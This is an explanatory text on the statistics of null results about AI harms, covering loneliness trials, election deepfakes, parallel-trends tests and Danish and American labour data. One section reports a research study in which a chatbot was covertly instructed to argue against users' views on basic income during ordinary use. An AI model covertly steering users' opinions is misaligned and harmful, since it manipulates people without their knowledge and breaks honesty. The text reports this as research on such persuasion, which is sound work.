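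The same study shows how unreliable self-reported exposure can be. At follow-up, the fourteen-day group reported much less AI use than the other group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was small and not significant. Some may have switched to other services, and people who share records may be unusual, but a study that relied on the survey answers could have badly overestimated u.

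### Following people for longer

None of these trials lasted more than about a month, and a two-week break from AI can reveal only the part of a harm that reverses in that time. If someone lost a friendship through years of AI use, a short break will not restore it. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell further among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, as we would expect if the effect builds up over time. But the study did not randomise when people opened their accounts, and early adopters differ from later ones in other ways.

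Longer studies exist, but most are surveys. *Living with AI Companions* found that people who kept using chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing a year later. Only 37% of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes four surveys over twelve months, in which lonelier people later used chatbots more and heavier users later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people later used chatbots more, but heavier use did not predict lower connection later. PsyPost reports that 979 of the 2,149 adults, drawn from four countries, answered all four surveys.

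One longer intervention found a benefit. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that loneliness among severely lonely students in China fell further when they used Replika, measured after one, three and five months. This doesn't contradict the deactivation trial, because a companion may help someone with almost nobody to talk to even if an assistant replaces small exchanges for someone who has colleagues and friends.

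### Counting fakes and counting votes

Dilution is even more severe in elections, because most voters never see any particular piece of AI content. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told a parliamentary committee that it had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful impact on election results in 2024, a year when about two billion people could vote and many observers expected convincing fakes to swing results. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) said more firmly that AI disinformation "did not meaningfully impact" the results in Britain, France and the European Parliament, and cited just 16 confirmed viral cases.

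A count of viral fakes is useful, but it doesn't measure how many votes changed. The Institute had two good reasons to expect a small effect. AI accounted for little of the misleading content in circulation, which implies that few voters were exposed (a low u), and the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already, which implies a small effect on those who were (a low d). If 5% of voters see a fake and it changes one in fifty of their votes, the total shift is 0.1 percentage points. But the Institute did not estimate either quantity, so its finding does not put an upper limit on the shift.

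Measuring a small shift in votes directly would take a very large study. If about half of voters support a candidate, the rule from the section on power, with its unrounded constant of 15.7, gives 15.7 × 0.25/0.01², or about 39,000 people in each group to detect a change of 1 percentage point. If only 30% of the exposed group actually saw the content, detecting a 1-point shift among those who did would take about 436,000 in each group. Yet a shift that small can reverse a close result, because moving 1% of voters from one side to the other in a two-candidate race changes the margin by 2 points.

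The 2024 findings also reflect much less exposure to AI content than voters have now. CETaS, the Turing Institute centre behind the election research, found new threats in the elections of 2025, including attempts to reduce turnout. For the American midterms of November 2026, Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million. The figure for the 2024 cycle was $50,000. Part of that increase may come from better detection, and advertising spending indicates exposure rather than effect. Even so, the argument that there is too little AI content to matter, which was reasonable in 2024, is much weaker now.

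### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Experiments leave little doubt that AI can change political opinions once a conversation starts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI does this better than expert humans, and notes that campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. But researchers usually pay people in these experiments to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot built to persuade them, so u is close to 1. It can be lower outside the experiments because voters at home can talk about something else.

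Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use and a single openly persuasive conversation in one sample. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

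The chatbot rarely had a chance to attempt its hidden persuasion. After five weeks, only a third of the people it targeted had encountered any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. That raised the share to 60%, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 SD (interval 0.00 to 0.07), just significant in a one-sided test. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. In a hypothetical ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion effect corresponds to 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation effect to 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

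Dilution explains only part of this tenfold gap. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who encountered a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.068 SD for each person reached, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap is probably due to a weaker message. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect also did not clearly grow with repeated exposure. Weekly surveys showed no increase, and people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages without changing their minds more.

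The result supports the argument that effects in experiments shrink in real campaigns. But, as Velez and colleagues say, it does not show that AI persuasion cannot decide an election. On the ballot question, the standard error of 1.36 points implies a minimum detectable effect of 3.8 points. Reliably detecting a 1-point shift with the same design would require about 37,000 people in total.

The real effect could be smaller or larger than the one the study measured. The team chose an issue on which few Americans have fixed views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, so a company would probably have less influence on opinions about abortion or a presidential race. But the hidden instruction was deliberately restrained, and a company could train its model to persuade instead of just instructing it. The company would risk losing customers, since even the restrained version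 made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

It is also unclear how often people discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Xinhua cites a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race. Both figures can be right, because someone who has hundreds of conversations a year might ask about a candidate in only one of them. The share of voters who ask about politics matters more for estimating u than the share of conversations that are about politics.

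### A bound for each user

Dilution, like "absence of evidence", can become an excuse for dismissing any null result. Researchers can prevent this by dividing their interval by u and publishing the result as a bound on the effect per user.

Suppose a study of 50,000 people excludes any rise in loneliness above 0.02 SD, and chatbot use differed by 10 percentage points between its groups. The bound for each user is 0.02/0.1, or 0.2 SD. A critic who believes that chatbots make their users lonelier by 0.5 SD can't dismiss this result just by saying that partial use diluted the effect. The critic would have to argue that use differed by less than 4 points, which other people can check. If the difference in use was close to zero, the bound would be very large, and readers could see that the study tested almost nothing.

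For the hidden persuasion experiment, this gives an upper limit of 3.7/0.51, or about 7 points on the ballot question for each person reached. That is much higher than the original limit, but still only a third of the open conversation's 21-point effect. Anyone who assumes that passing remarks persuade as much as an open conversation has to explain this difference.

Dividing by u enlarges the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so a null result remains null. The division assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through use. The resulting bound applies to people whose use the assignment changed, who may differ from the heaviest users. Because u is an estimate, a cautious analyst divides by the low end of its plausible range.

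Both bounds are worth publishing because they serve different purposes. A parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot needs the effect on a user, while an election official needs the total shift in votes. The undivided estimate measures that shift directly if exposure in the study matches exposure in the country.

Short follow-up has no equally simple correction, because nobody knows how the effect would grow over time. If it grew in a straight line, an upper bound of 0.05 SD after four weeks would become 0.65 SD after a year. If it levelled off within days, the bound would still be 0.05 SD after a year. Researchers can at least measure the outcome every week and report the largest growth rate consistent with the data. Critics who expect slow harm would then have to say when it should become detectable.

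Nobody could calculate a per-viewer bound for the 2024 elections, because nobody outside the platforms knew how many voters had seen each fake. Sam Stockwell, who led the Turing Institute's research, called the lack of evidence reassuring and, in the same statement, called for researchers to get better access to the platforms' data (UK Tech News, *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims*, 2024).

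## Comparing trends: when a precise zero can still be wrong

A study can have a large sample, a common outcome and a wide gap in AI use between its groups, and still estimate zero effect when the harm is serious. This is a particular risk in research on jobs. Researchers can't randomly assign whole occupations to be exposed to AI, so they compare how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations. The estimate is right only if employment in both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

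### What the comparison measures

Suppose employment in each group stands at 100 before a new AI model arrives, and researchers measure it again three years later.

| | Before | After | Change | Change without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 100 | 103 | +3 | +7 |
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 103 | +3 | +3 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the less exposed one, which is zero. Nobody can observe the last column. In this example employers were short of programmers and analysts, so the exposed occupations would have grown by 7% without AI, 4 points more than the others. AI removed those 4 points. Subtracting one change from the other correctly takes out the growth that both groups shared, but it leaves in the extra growth that only the exposed group would have had. In general,

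estimate = true effect + difference in underlying trends

and here −4 + 4 = 0. Parallel trends is the assumption that the last term is zero.

With a standard error of 0.5 points, the researchers would report a 95% interval from −1 to +1, and the true effect would lie far outside it. As with the biased version of the Narrow study, more data would not help, because the interval accounts only for sampling error.

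But a critic can't dismiss every null result this way. For a true 4% fall to produce an estimate within a point of zero, the groups' underlying trends must differ by 3 to 5 points in the direction that offsets the fall, which would be a coincidence. The larger the supposed harm, the larger the difference in trends needed to cancel it. If researchers in several countries find zero with different comparison groups, the coincidence has to happen in each study. But almost any small difference between the groups' trends could hide a harm of half a point.

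### The usual test of earlier trends

Researchers normally defend the assumption by looking at the years before AI arrived. If the groups moved together then, they would probably have kept doing so without AI. Many papers include an event-study plot, which shows the gap between the groups in each earlier year relative to the gap in the last year before the change, and report no significant difference in trends. That finding is itself a null result, and it is often inconclusive.

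Suppose that researchers have three years of data from before AI and three from after, and that employment in exposed jobs was already growing 0.5 points a year faster than other employment. They estimate this drift correctly, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The p-value is 0.21, so the test finds no significant difference in prior trends. It would detect a drift of this size only about a quarter of the time. The middle of the later period is three years after the middle of the earlier one, so if the drift continues, it adds 1.5 points to the estimate, enough to make a real fall of 1.5% look like zero.

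The interval for the drift runs from −0.3 to 1.3 points a year. Over three years, that allows a bias of about −0.9 to 3.9 points, a range much wider than the sampling error of a precise study. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 1.1 points a year, which would produce a bias of 3.4 points.

A pass therefore provides little evidence that the trends were parallel. The study would pass 95% of the time if they were parallel, and 76% of the time with a drift of 0.5 points a year. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise their probability of parallel trends from 50% to 56%.

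In *Pre-test with Caution*, Jonathan Roth, an economist at Brown University, checked how common this problem is. He found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals between 2014 and mid-2018. Only 12 had usable data, reported standard errors and met his other conditions for a reanalysis. None of the 12 discussed how large an earlier trend its data could rule out, and several judged the plot by eye without naming a formal criterion.

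Roth then simulated each of the 12 studies with a straight-line drift that the study's own test would detect half the time. In the worst case, the bias from the drift was larger than the effect the paper had reported, and the 95% interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. For another paper, the interval still contained the true effect 91% of the time. With drifts large enough for the test to detect 80% of the time, the bias was often about as large as the published effect.

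These papers had reported effects, but the same arithmetic applies to papers that report none. Roth points out that the sample may exaggerate the problem, because journals may prefer papers whose earlier trends are statistically insignificant, and weak tests produce more of those. The simulations assume a straight-line drift. A drift that speeds up would be harder to detect and would bias the estimate more, and the opposite would be true of one that levels off.

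Among studies with a real drift, those that pass the pre-trend test tend to be more biased than the drift alone would make them. Researchers measure every gap from the same reference year. Suppose employment in exposed jobs is gaining on the rest, but chance makes it look low in that year. The earlier gains then look smaller, which helps the study pass, and the later gains look too large because they start from too low a base. Passing the test made the bias worse in 10 of Roth's 12 cases when the outcome was the average effect, and increased it by up to 48% for a drift that the test would catch half the time. In a study of AI and jobs, the extra bias would hide more of the harm.

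Medical researchers have the same habits. Bilinski and Hatfield reviewed all 51 difference-in-differences papers in two leading American medical journals from 2018 to 2022 in *Nothing to See Here?* (2018, revised January 2026). In 27 of them, researchers plotted the trends and judged by eye that they were parallel. In 18, they tested for a difference in slope and treated a p-value above 0.05 as evidence that there was none.

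With enough data, the usual test errs in the opposite direction. A drift of 0.05 points a year with a standard error of 0.02 is statistically significant, so a reader might reject the study, even though the drift would bias the result by only 0.15 points over three years. Readers who dismiss a bounded null for this reason, like those who accept a weak one, are judging the drift by its p-value instead of its size.

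### Requiring evidence that trends were close

Bilinski and Hatfield propose reversing the burden of proof. Researchers would start from the hypothesis that the drift is large enough to matter, and call the trends acceptable only if they can reject it with the data. This is a non-inferiority test, which drug companies use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

They also change what researchers measure. Few people have a view on whether 0.5 points a year is a lot, so Bilinski and Hatfield express the drift as its effect on the final result. Researchers estimate the effect of AI twice, once assuming parallel trends and once allowing the exposed group its own straight-line trend. The difference between the two estimates is the bias that the drift would cause. When researchers average over all the periods before and after the change, and have data on every group in every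 period, this difference is

bias = (T/2) × yearly drift

where T is the number of years in the study. With three years before and three after, a drift of 0.5 points gives 3 × 0.5, or 1.5 points, as before. The researchers pass only if the upper end of the interval for this bias is below a margin fixed in advance.

The study in the example passed the usual test but would fail this one for any margin below 3.9 points. Failing would mean that the data can't rule out diverging trends, not that the trends diverged. If the trends were parallel, the researchers would need about eleven times as much data to have an 80% chance of ruling out a bias of 1 point.

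For a null result about harm, the one-sided version of the test is appropriate because the main concern is a drift that favours the exposed group and hides a loss. If researchers also worry about blaming AI for a decline that had already begun, they can use an equivalence test, which requires the drift to be small in both directions. They can apply either test to a straight-line trend or to the yearly gaps in an event-study plot.

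All these tests use data from before AI arrived, so their conclusions apply to the later period only if the earlier pattern would have continued without AI. The documentation of the did package, a widely used program for this kind of analysis, warns that parallel trends before a treatment do not establish that the trends would have stayed parallel without it. Even if two groups followed identical trends before AI, a shock that arrives at the same time as AI and hits only one group can still bias the comparison.

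### Correcting for a trend

A researcher who finds a drift can also subtract it, by extending the earlier trend in a straight line and measuring the effect from that line. In the example, a result of zero would become a fall of 1.5%. This works well only if the trend would have continued. For example, people who enter job-training programmes have often just had a bad year, and their earnings would have partly recovered anyway. Extending the earlier fall would attribute the whole recovery to the programme.

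American unemployment data show how much this choice matters. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tracked unemployment risk by occupation. Workers in exposed occupations usually have a much lower risk than others. Their risk began to rise from a low point in early 2022, well before ChatGPT came out that November, and levelled off after the release.

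The risk began rising months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have started the rise. But a researcher who compared average risk before and after the release could easily blame ChatGPT for it. Another who extended the 2022 rise in a straight line would expect the risk to keep climbing and could conclude that ChatGPT had protected these workers. If early 2022 was simply an unusually good time for them, both researchers would be wrong. When a null result depends on a particular correction for the earlier trend, researchers should explain why they chose it.

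*Pre-test with Caution* (Roth 2020), an earlier draft with more on the alternatives, describes a method that doesn't require a straight-line trend. Researchers find a second outcome that responds to the suspected disturbance but not to the policy, and use it to measure the disturbance. In a study of the minimum wage and youth employment, adult employment could be that outcome, because a local downturn affects both groups while the minimum wage mostly affects the young. A study of AI would need a kind of employment that follows the same business cycle as exposed office work but that AI doesn't affect, and such jobs are becoming hard to find.

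### How large a violation would overturn the result

Researchers can also drop the assumption of parallel trends and report how much their conclusion depends on it. In *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) developed confidence intervals that remain valid if the trends diverge by no more than a stated amount. In the 2019 version, a number M limits how far the difference in trends may depart from a straight line, so at M = 0 the earlier drift is assumed to continue at exactly the same rate.

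*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, the version that Rambachan and Roth published in 2023, includes a limit that is easier to explain. In each period after the change, the gap between the groups may move by up to M times its largest movement in any period before the change. Setting M = 1 allows movements as large as the largest earlier one, and M = 2 allows movements twice that size.

Suppose the gap never moved by more than 0.5 points in a year before AI, and three years after AI's arrival the estimate is zero, with an interval from −1 to +1. At M = 1, the gap could have moved by up to 1.5 points over those three years even without AI, so the interval widens by 1.5 points at each end.

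| M | Allowed drift over three years | Range for the true effect | Excludes a 3% fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −1% to +1% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.75 points | −1.75% to +1.75% | Yes |
| 1 | 1.5 points | −2.5% to +2.5% | Yes |
| 2 | 3 points | −4% to +4% | No |

(The table treats the earlier movements as known exactly. The full method allows for error in measuring them, which generally makes the ranges wider.)

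The claim that AI has not cut employment by 3% holds until M reaches about 1.3, which Rambachan and Roth call the breakdown value. People who know the labour market can then debate whether the gap could have moved in the same direction for three years running, each time by a third more than its largest move in any earlier year. If that seems far-fetched, the null result is strong evidence against a 3% fall. It may seem plausible, though, if the period included a pandemic or a sudden rise in interest rates.

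Trend bias usually grows with time. Rambachan and Roth reanalysed a study of a tax cut for French restaurants and found that the first-year rise in profits held up under a wide range of assumptions, while the effects four years later were more sensitive to those assumptions. In studies of AI, a short follow-up can miss harms that build up slowly, but a long one gives even a small drift time to become a large bias.

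### Danish adopters and non-adopters

The most precise null result on AI and earnings comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the main survey in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly official records of earnings, hours and occupation, so the results on pay do not rely on workers' memories.

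The study first appeared in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. According to FlowingData (2025), quoting a news report, its confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. A later abstract under the same title replaced that figure with 2%, which is also the limit in the current version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026).

Humlum and Vestergaard compare people who used a chatbot for work with people in the same occupation, of similar age, gender and experience, who did not. This is better than comparing occupations, as Anthropic's study of unemployment does, because it avoids the problem in the first table, where programmers and less exposed workers had different prospects. But people and employers chose whether to adopt AI, and those who did may already have been doing better.

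Adopters earned about 9% more than comparable non-adopters if their employer encouraged chatbots, and about 4% more if it didn't. The records show that the whole gap existed before ChatGPT, but a survey taken at one moment would have made chatbots appear to raise pay a lot. Relative to November 2022, neither group of adopters had gained or lost detectably by December 2024.

A constant gap between adopters and non-adopters cancels out in difference-in-differences, but a growing gap biases the estimate. Humlum and Vestergaard report in a footnote that adopters were on "slightly stronger labor market trends" before ChatGPT. Their month-by-month estimates leave this trend in, where readers can see it, and rule out changes larger than 3%. Their pooled estimates, one for each year, subtract a straight-line trend for adopters and rule out changes larger than 2%.

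So the 2% depends on the straight line. Humlum and Vestergaard fit that line to the whole period, including the two years after ChatGPT. If AI changed earnings gradually, the line would absorb part of the change, and the correction would remove it. They acknowledge this when explaining their results on job switching. By December 2024, adopters had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-adopters, yet the pooled estimate is only 1.3%.

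Suppose AI steadily reduced adopters' pay from November 2022, leaving it 4% lower by the end of 2024. By a rough calculation, the pooled method, applied to the 48 months in the paper's charts, would show a fall of just under 2% for 2024. The estimate is smaller partly because it averages over the year and partly because the trend line absorbs some of the loss.

The month-by-month estimates could hide a loss, because adopters' earnings were already rising faster than non-adopters' and that trend may have continued. If the trend added 0.5% a year, an estimate of zero after two years would mean a loss of 1%. A cautious reader might therefore rule out losses above 2% if the effect arrived soon after ChatGPT and stayed constant, but only losses above 3% or 4% if it built up gradually. These limits are still tighter than those from most null results on AI's harms.

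### How much the Danish result bounds

Humlum and Vestergaard define an adopter as anyone who has ever used a chatbot for work. That covers 64% of the workers surveyed, but only 16% used one daily, so the average effect could be small because most use was light. They checked for this and found no detectable change in earnings among daily users, early adopters, or people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

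The average adopter reported saving about 3% of working time. Even if employers had paid workers for all the time saved, earnings would have risen by only about 3%, not far above the smallest gain the study could rule out. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against large gains or losses than against workers having received some of the benefit.

The results for single occupations are much weaker. Splitting the sample into eleven occupations widens each confidence interval, and Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution about these estimates. The 2025 report quoted by FlowingData said that chatbots had no significant impact "in any occupation", but the 2% limit does not apply to journalists or software developers taken alone.

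They also checked that the design can detect an effect. The rise in job switching was statistically significant, with no sign of a trend before ChatGPT, so the data and method are precise enough to detect an effect of a few per cent. The cause of the switching is less clear. Chatbots may have helped people move into new occupations, or people who had just changed occupation may have found chatbots especially useful.

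For a study of harm, the most serious gap is that the survey sampled only people who were working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. A copywriter who lost a job to AI in 2023 and left the field could not take part, so the comparison of adopters with non-adopters provides little evidence about the people who were hurt most.

A second comparison partly fills this gap. Humlum and Vestergaard grouped workplaces by whether employers encouraged chatbot use. They then used the official records to follow everyone who had worked there before ChatGPT, including those who later left. Hours changed no differently for people from workplaces that encouraged chatbots than for the others. Total employment in the surveyed occupations didn't differ either, and the estimates rule out effects on total hours above 2%. But the sample could not include workplaces that had closed or cut the whole occupation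 by mid-2024.

This comparison is also diluted, because about 40% of workers had tried chatbots even where employers did nothing to promote them, and encouragement raised that share by about 36 percentage points. If encouragement affects employment only through use, dividing 2% by 0.36 gives a limit of about 5.5% for a workplace that went from no users to all users.

### Harm that reaches both groups

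Even with perfectly parallel trends, the comparison measures only how much more AI affected one group than the other. If AI also affects non-adopters, the formula becomes

estimate = effect on adopters − effect on non-adopters + difference in underlying trends

Suppose chatbots make marketing copy so cheap that clients pay everyone in the trade less. If adopters and non-adopters both lose 5% of their earnings, comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of zero. If adopters make up part of the loss by working faster and lose only 2%, the estimate is a gain of 3%, even though AI has made both groups poorer. Economists call the common effect that this comparison leaves out the "missing intercept".

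Humlum and Vestergaard offer several arguments that the common effect is small. Non-adopters at workplaces that encouraged chatbots fared about the same as non-adopters elsewhere, which is evidence against spillovers between colleagues but not against effects that spread through a whole market.

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared the 11 occupations with the rest of the Danish economy. These occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings before and after ChatGPT, and they cite similar findings from Finland and the United States. A collapse would have shown up in this comparison, but a 3% fall in hours would lower the share only from 20% to 19.5%. Treating a stable share as evidence of no effect also requires assuming parallel trends again, this time between quite different occupations.

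A third argument relies on an economic model in which AI affects non-adopters only if it changes what happens to adopters, for example when adopting firms expand and take non-adopters' customers. Because adopters' earnings and employment hardly changed, the model implies that non-adopters were little affected too. The reasoning is sound within the model, which treats AI as a tool that makes workers more productive. But the model leaves out clients who use a chatbot instead of hiring anyone, whose choice would reduce demand for adopters and non-adopters alike.

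Finally, Humlum and Vestergaard asked people directly whether chatbots had affected their earnings. Among non-adopters, 99.5% said no, as did 97.7% of adopters. If AI had led to pay cuts, some of them would probably have noticed. But a pay rise that never came is much harder to notice, and people who were never hired were not surveyed.

In Denmark, the share of workers aged 22 to 25 in the 11 occupations was about 8% in October 2022, and it fell by about 0.6 percentage points over the next two years. A Stanford study of payroll records found a similar decline in exposed occupations in the United States. The Danish share did not fall detectably more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged them, Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14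 points, which is less than a quarter of the decline.

This is a useful bound on what adopting firms did differently, but it does not bound AI's total effect. If managers everywhere stopped hiring graduates because they expected AI to do the work soon, firms with and without chatbots would have cut back together, and the comparison would not detect the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause, alongside changes in the wider economy. To separate the two, researchers would need other evidence, such as what managers planned when they froze hiring, or a comparison with countries or industries where nobody expected AI to matter.

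### Effects that come later

The Danish records in the study end in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard did find that employers were reorganising work and that many people had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* quotes Humlum as saying that headline figures on jobs and wages "will miss the transformation already underway". Earlier technologies also took years to show up in economic statistics, which is a good reason not to extend the null result into 2026, but is not evidence that a large effect is coming. Flat earnings are equally consistent with AI changing how people work without ever changing their pay much.

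Because Statistics Denmark keeps updating its records, researchers can easily repeat the analysis with newer data, but the comparison will get harder. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had already used one by late 2024. As the remaining non-adopters become fewer and more unusual, their earnings become a less plausible guide to what everyone else would have earned without AI.

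## Averages that hide concentrated harm

Most studies of AI report a single average effect. The Danish study, for example, ruled out changes in earnings larger than 2% for the average adopter, but a few adopters could have lost far more. An average can be precise and unbiased and still miss a serious harm to a small group. Researchers studying the same labour market have reached different conclusions partly because some looked at all workers and others looked at the youngest.

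### How a small group disappears

If AI has an effect d on a share s of people and no effect on the rest, then

average effect = s × d

Suppose a chatbot makes 4% of its users lonelier by 0.5 SD, which psychologists call a medium-sized effect. Average loneliness rises by 0.02 SD, and by the rule of 16 researchers would need 40,000 people in each group to detect it. The formula resembles the one for partial use, but better compliance would not help if everyone in the chatbot group already uses the chatbot daily.

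Testing the affected people directly would help. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Dividing the effect by its standard error gives the strength of the signal:

signal in the whole sample = s × d / (σ√(2/n))

Each group contains sn of the affected people. Among them the effect is d, but the standard error grows to σ√(2/(sn)), so

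signal in the affected group = √s × d / (σ√(2/n))

The second signal is 1/√s times as strong as the first. At s = 4% it is five times as strong, even though the researchers have discarded 96% of their data. They would need only 64 affected people in each group, and a random sample of 1,600 would contain that many.

This assumes that researchers know whom the chatbot affects. If they test a group containing a share g of all users and a share c of the harmed users, the signal is c/√g times the signal in the whole sample. A group with 4% of all users is therefore worth testing alone only if it includes more than a fifth of the harmed users, and a group with 25% only if it includes more than half.

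Researchers who can't guess who is vulnerable can count severe outcomes instead of comparing averages. If a chatbot pushed 2% of users from ordinary into severe loneliness, a shift of 2 SD each, average loneliness would rise by 0.04 SD, and detecting that would take 10,000 people in each group. If 5% of people were severely lonely to begin with, detecting the rise from 5% to 7% would take about 2,300 people in each group.

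The same formula limits what a critic can claim. If a study rules out an average loss above b, and everyone outside a group of share s neither gained nor lost, the average loss within the group cannot exceed b/s. For example, a study that excludes an average fall in pay of more than 0.5% also excludes a fall of more than 12.5% for any 4% of workers, if other workers' pay didn't change. Someone who says that AI has halved the pay of that 4% would have to show that other workers' pay rose enough to keep the average fall within 0.5%.

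### Gains that cancel losses

One possible explanation is that other people gained. With two groups,

average effect = s₁ × d₁ + s₂ × d₂

If a tenth of freelancers lose 30% of their income and the rest gain 3.3%, average income barely changes. In the last example, if the other 96% of workers gained 1% each, the largest loss consistent with the data for the remaining 4% would rise from 12.5% to about 36%.

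Changes in hiring and departures can also cancel out. A firm with 1,000 employees might normally lose 150 people a year and hire 150. If both numbers fall to 110, it still has 1,000 employees. A study of headcount would find no change, even though openings for newcomers have fallen by more than a quarter.

Unemployment figures can also miss these newcomers. Some stop looking for work, so they aren't counted as unemployed. Others are counted but have never had a job, so studies that sort unemployed people by their last occupation, such as Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison, cannot label them as exposed or unexposed.

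### The whole workforce and the youngest workers

The best known null result for the whole American workforce comes from the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and their co-authors compared changes in the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with changes over similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. The mix had changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs.

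The Yale Budget Lab study measured change in the mix of occupations with a dissimilarity index, according to an October 2025 Datamation article, *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. The index adds up the sizes of the changes in every occupation's share of employment and halves the total, which gives the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. It does not change if a firm replaces its junior programmers with senior ones, because both belong to the same occupation.

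Gimbel and colleagues acknowledged that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would clearly detect a burning house. They also said their result was consistent with emerging evidence of harm to people early in their careers. Their historical comparison is also limited because computers were changing jobs too. A pace of change similar to the computer era's is evidence against a sudden collapse, but AI could still be having as large an effect as computers did.

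In June 2026, *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Budget Lab researchers still saw no major unemployment from AI and an impact similar to the internet's in its early days. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* adds that the length of unemployment among people from jobs highly exposed to AI has been stable.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for harm concentrated in a small group of workers. They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups, using published scores for how far a language model could speed up each job's tasks. The table gives employment changes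 from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |

The headline figure of 19% comes from the last two rows. If employment of young people in exposed jobs had kept pace with that of their peers, it would be at 110% of its starting level. It is at 89%, which is 19% lower (89/110 ≈ 0.81).

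These rows also show how wider averages hide the harm. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups, which held 57% of the jobs, and rose by 10% in the others, so it fell by about 2% for the whole age group (0.57 × (−11) + 0.43 × 10). People of that age make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their loss of exposed jobs lowered total employment by at most about 0.6%, in a sample that grew by 6%.

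An index of occupations would hardly move either. If the most exposed fifth of occupations began with 20% of all jobs and grew by 4% while total employment grew by 6%, its share would fall only to 19.6%. Gimbel's team and Brynjolfsson's team at Stanford can therefore both be right. The null result for the whole workforce counts against claims of mass displacement, which Brynjolfsson's team also rejects, but it provides almost no evidence about graduates looking for a first job.

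The payroll records show that the gap arose because fewer young people were starting exposed jobs. Departures also fell, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what layoffs would produce.

### How precise the youth gap is

In a separate analysis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, using firms they could follow from 2018. The data cover millions of workers, but exposure varies only between occupations, of which there were about 600. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 17.9% relative to the least exposed, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from 10.8% to 25%.

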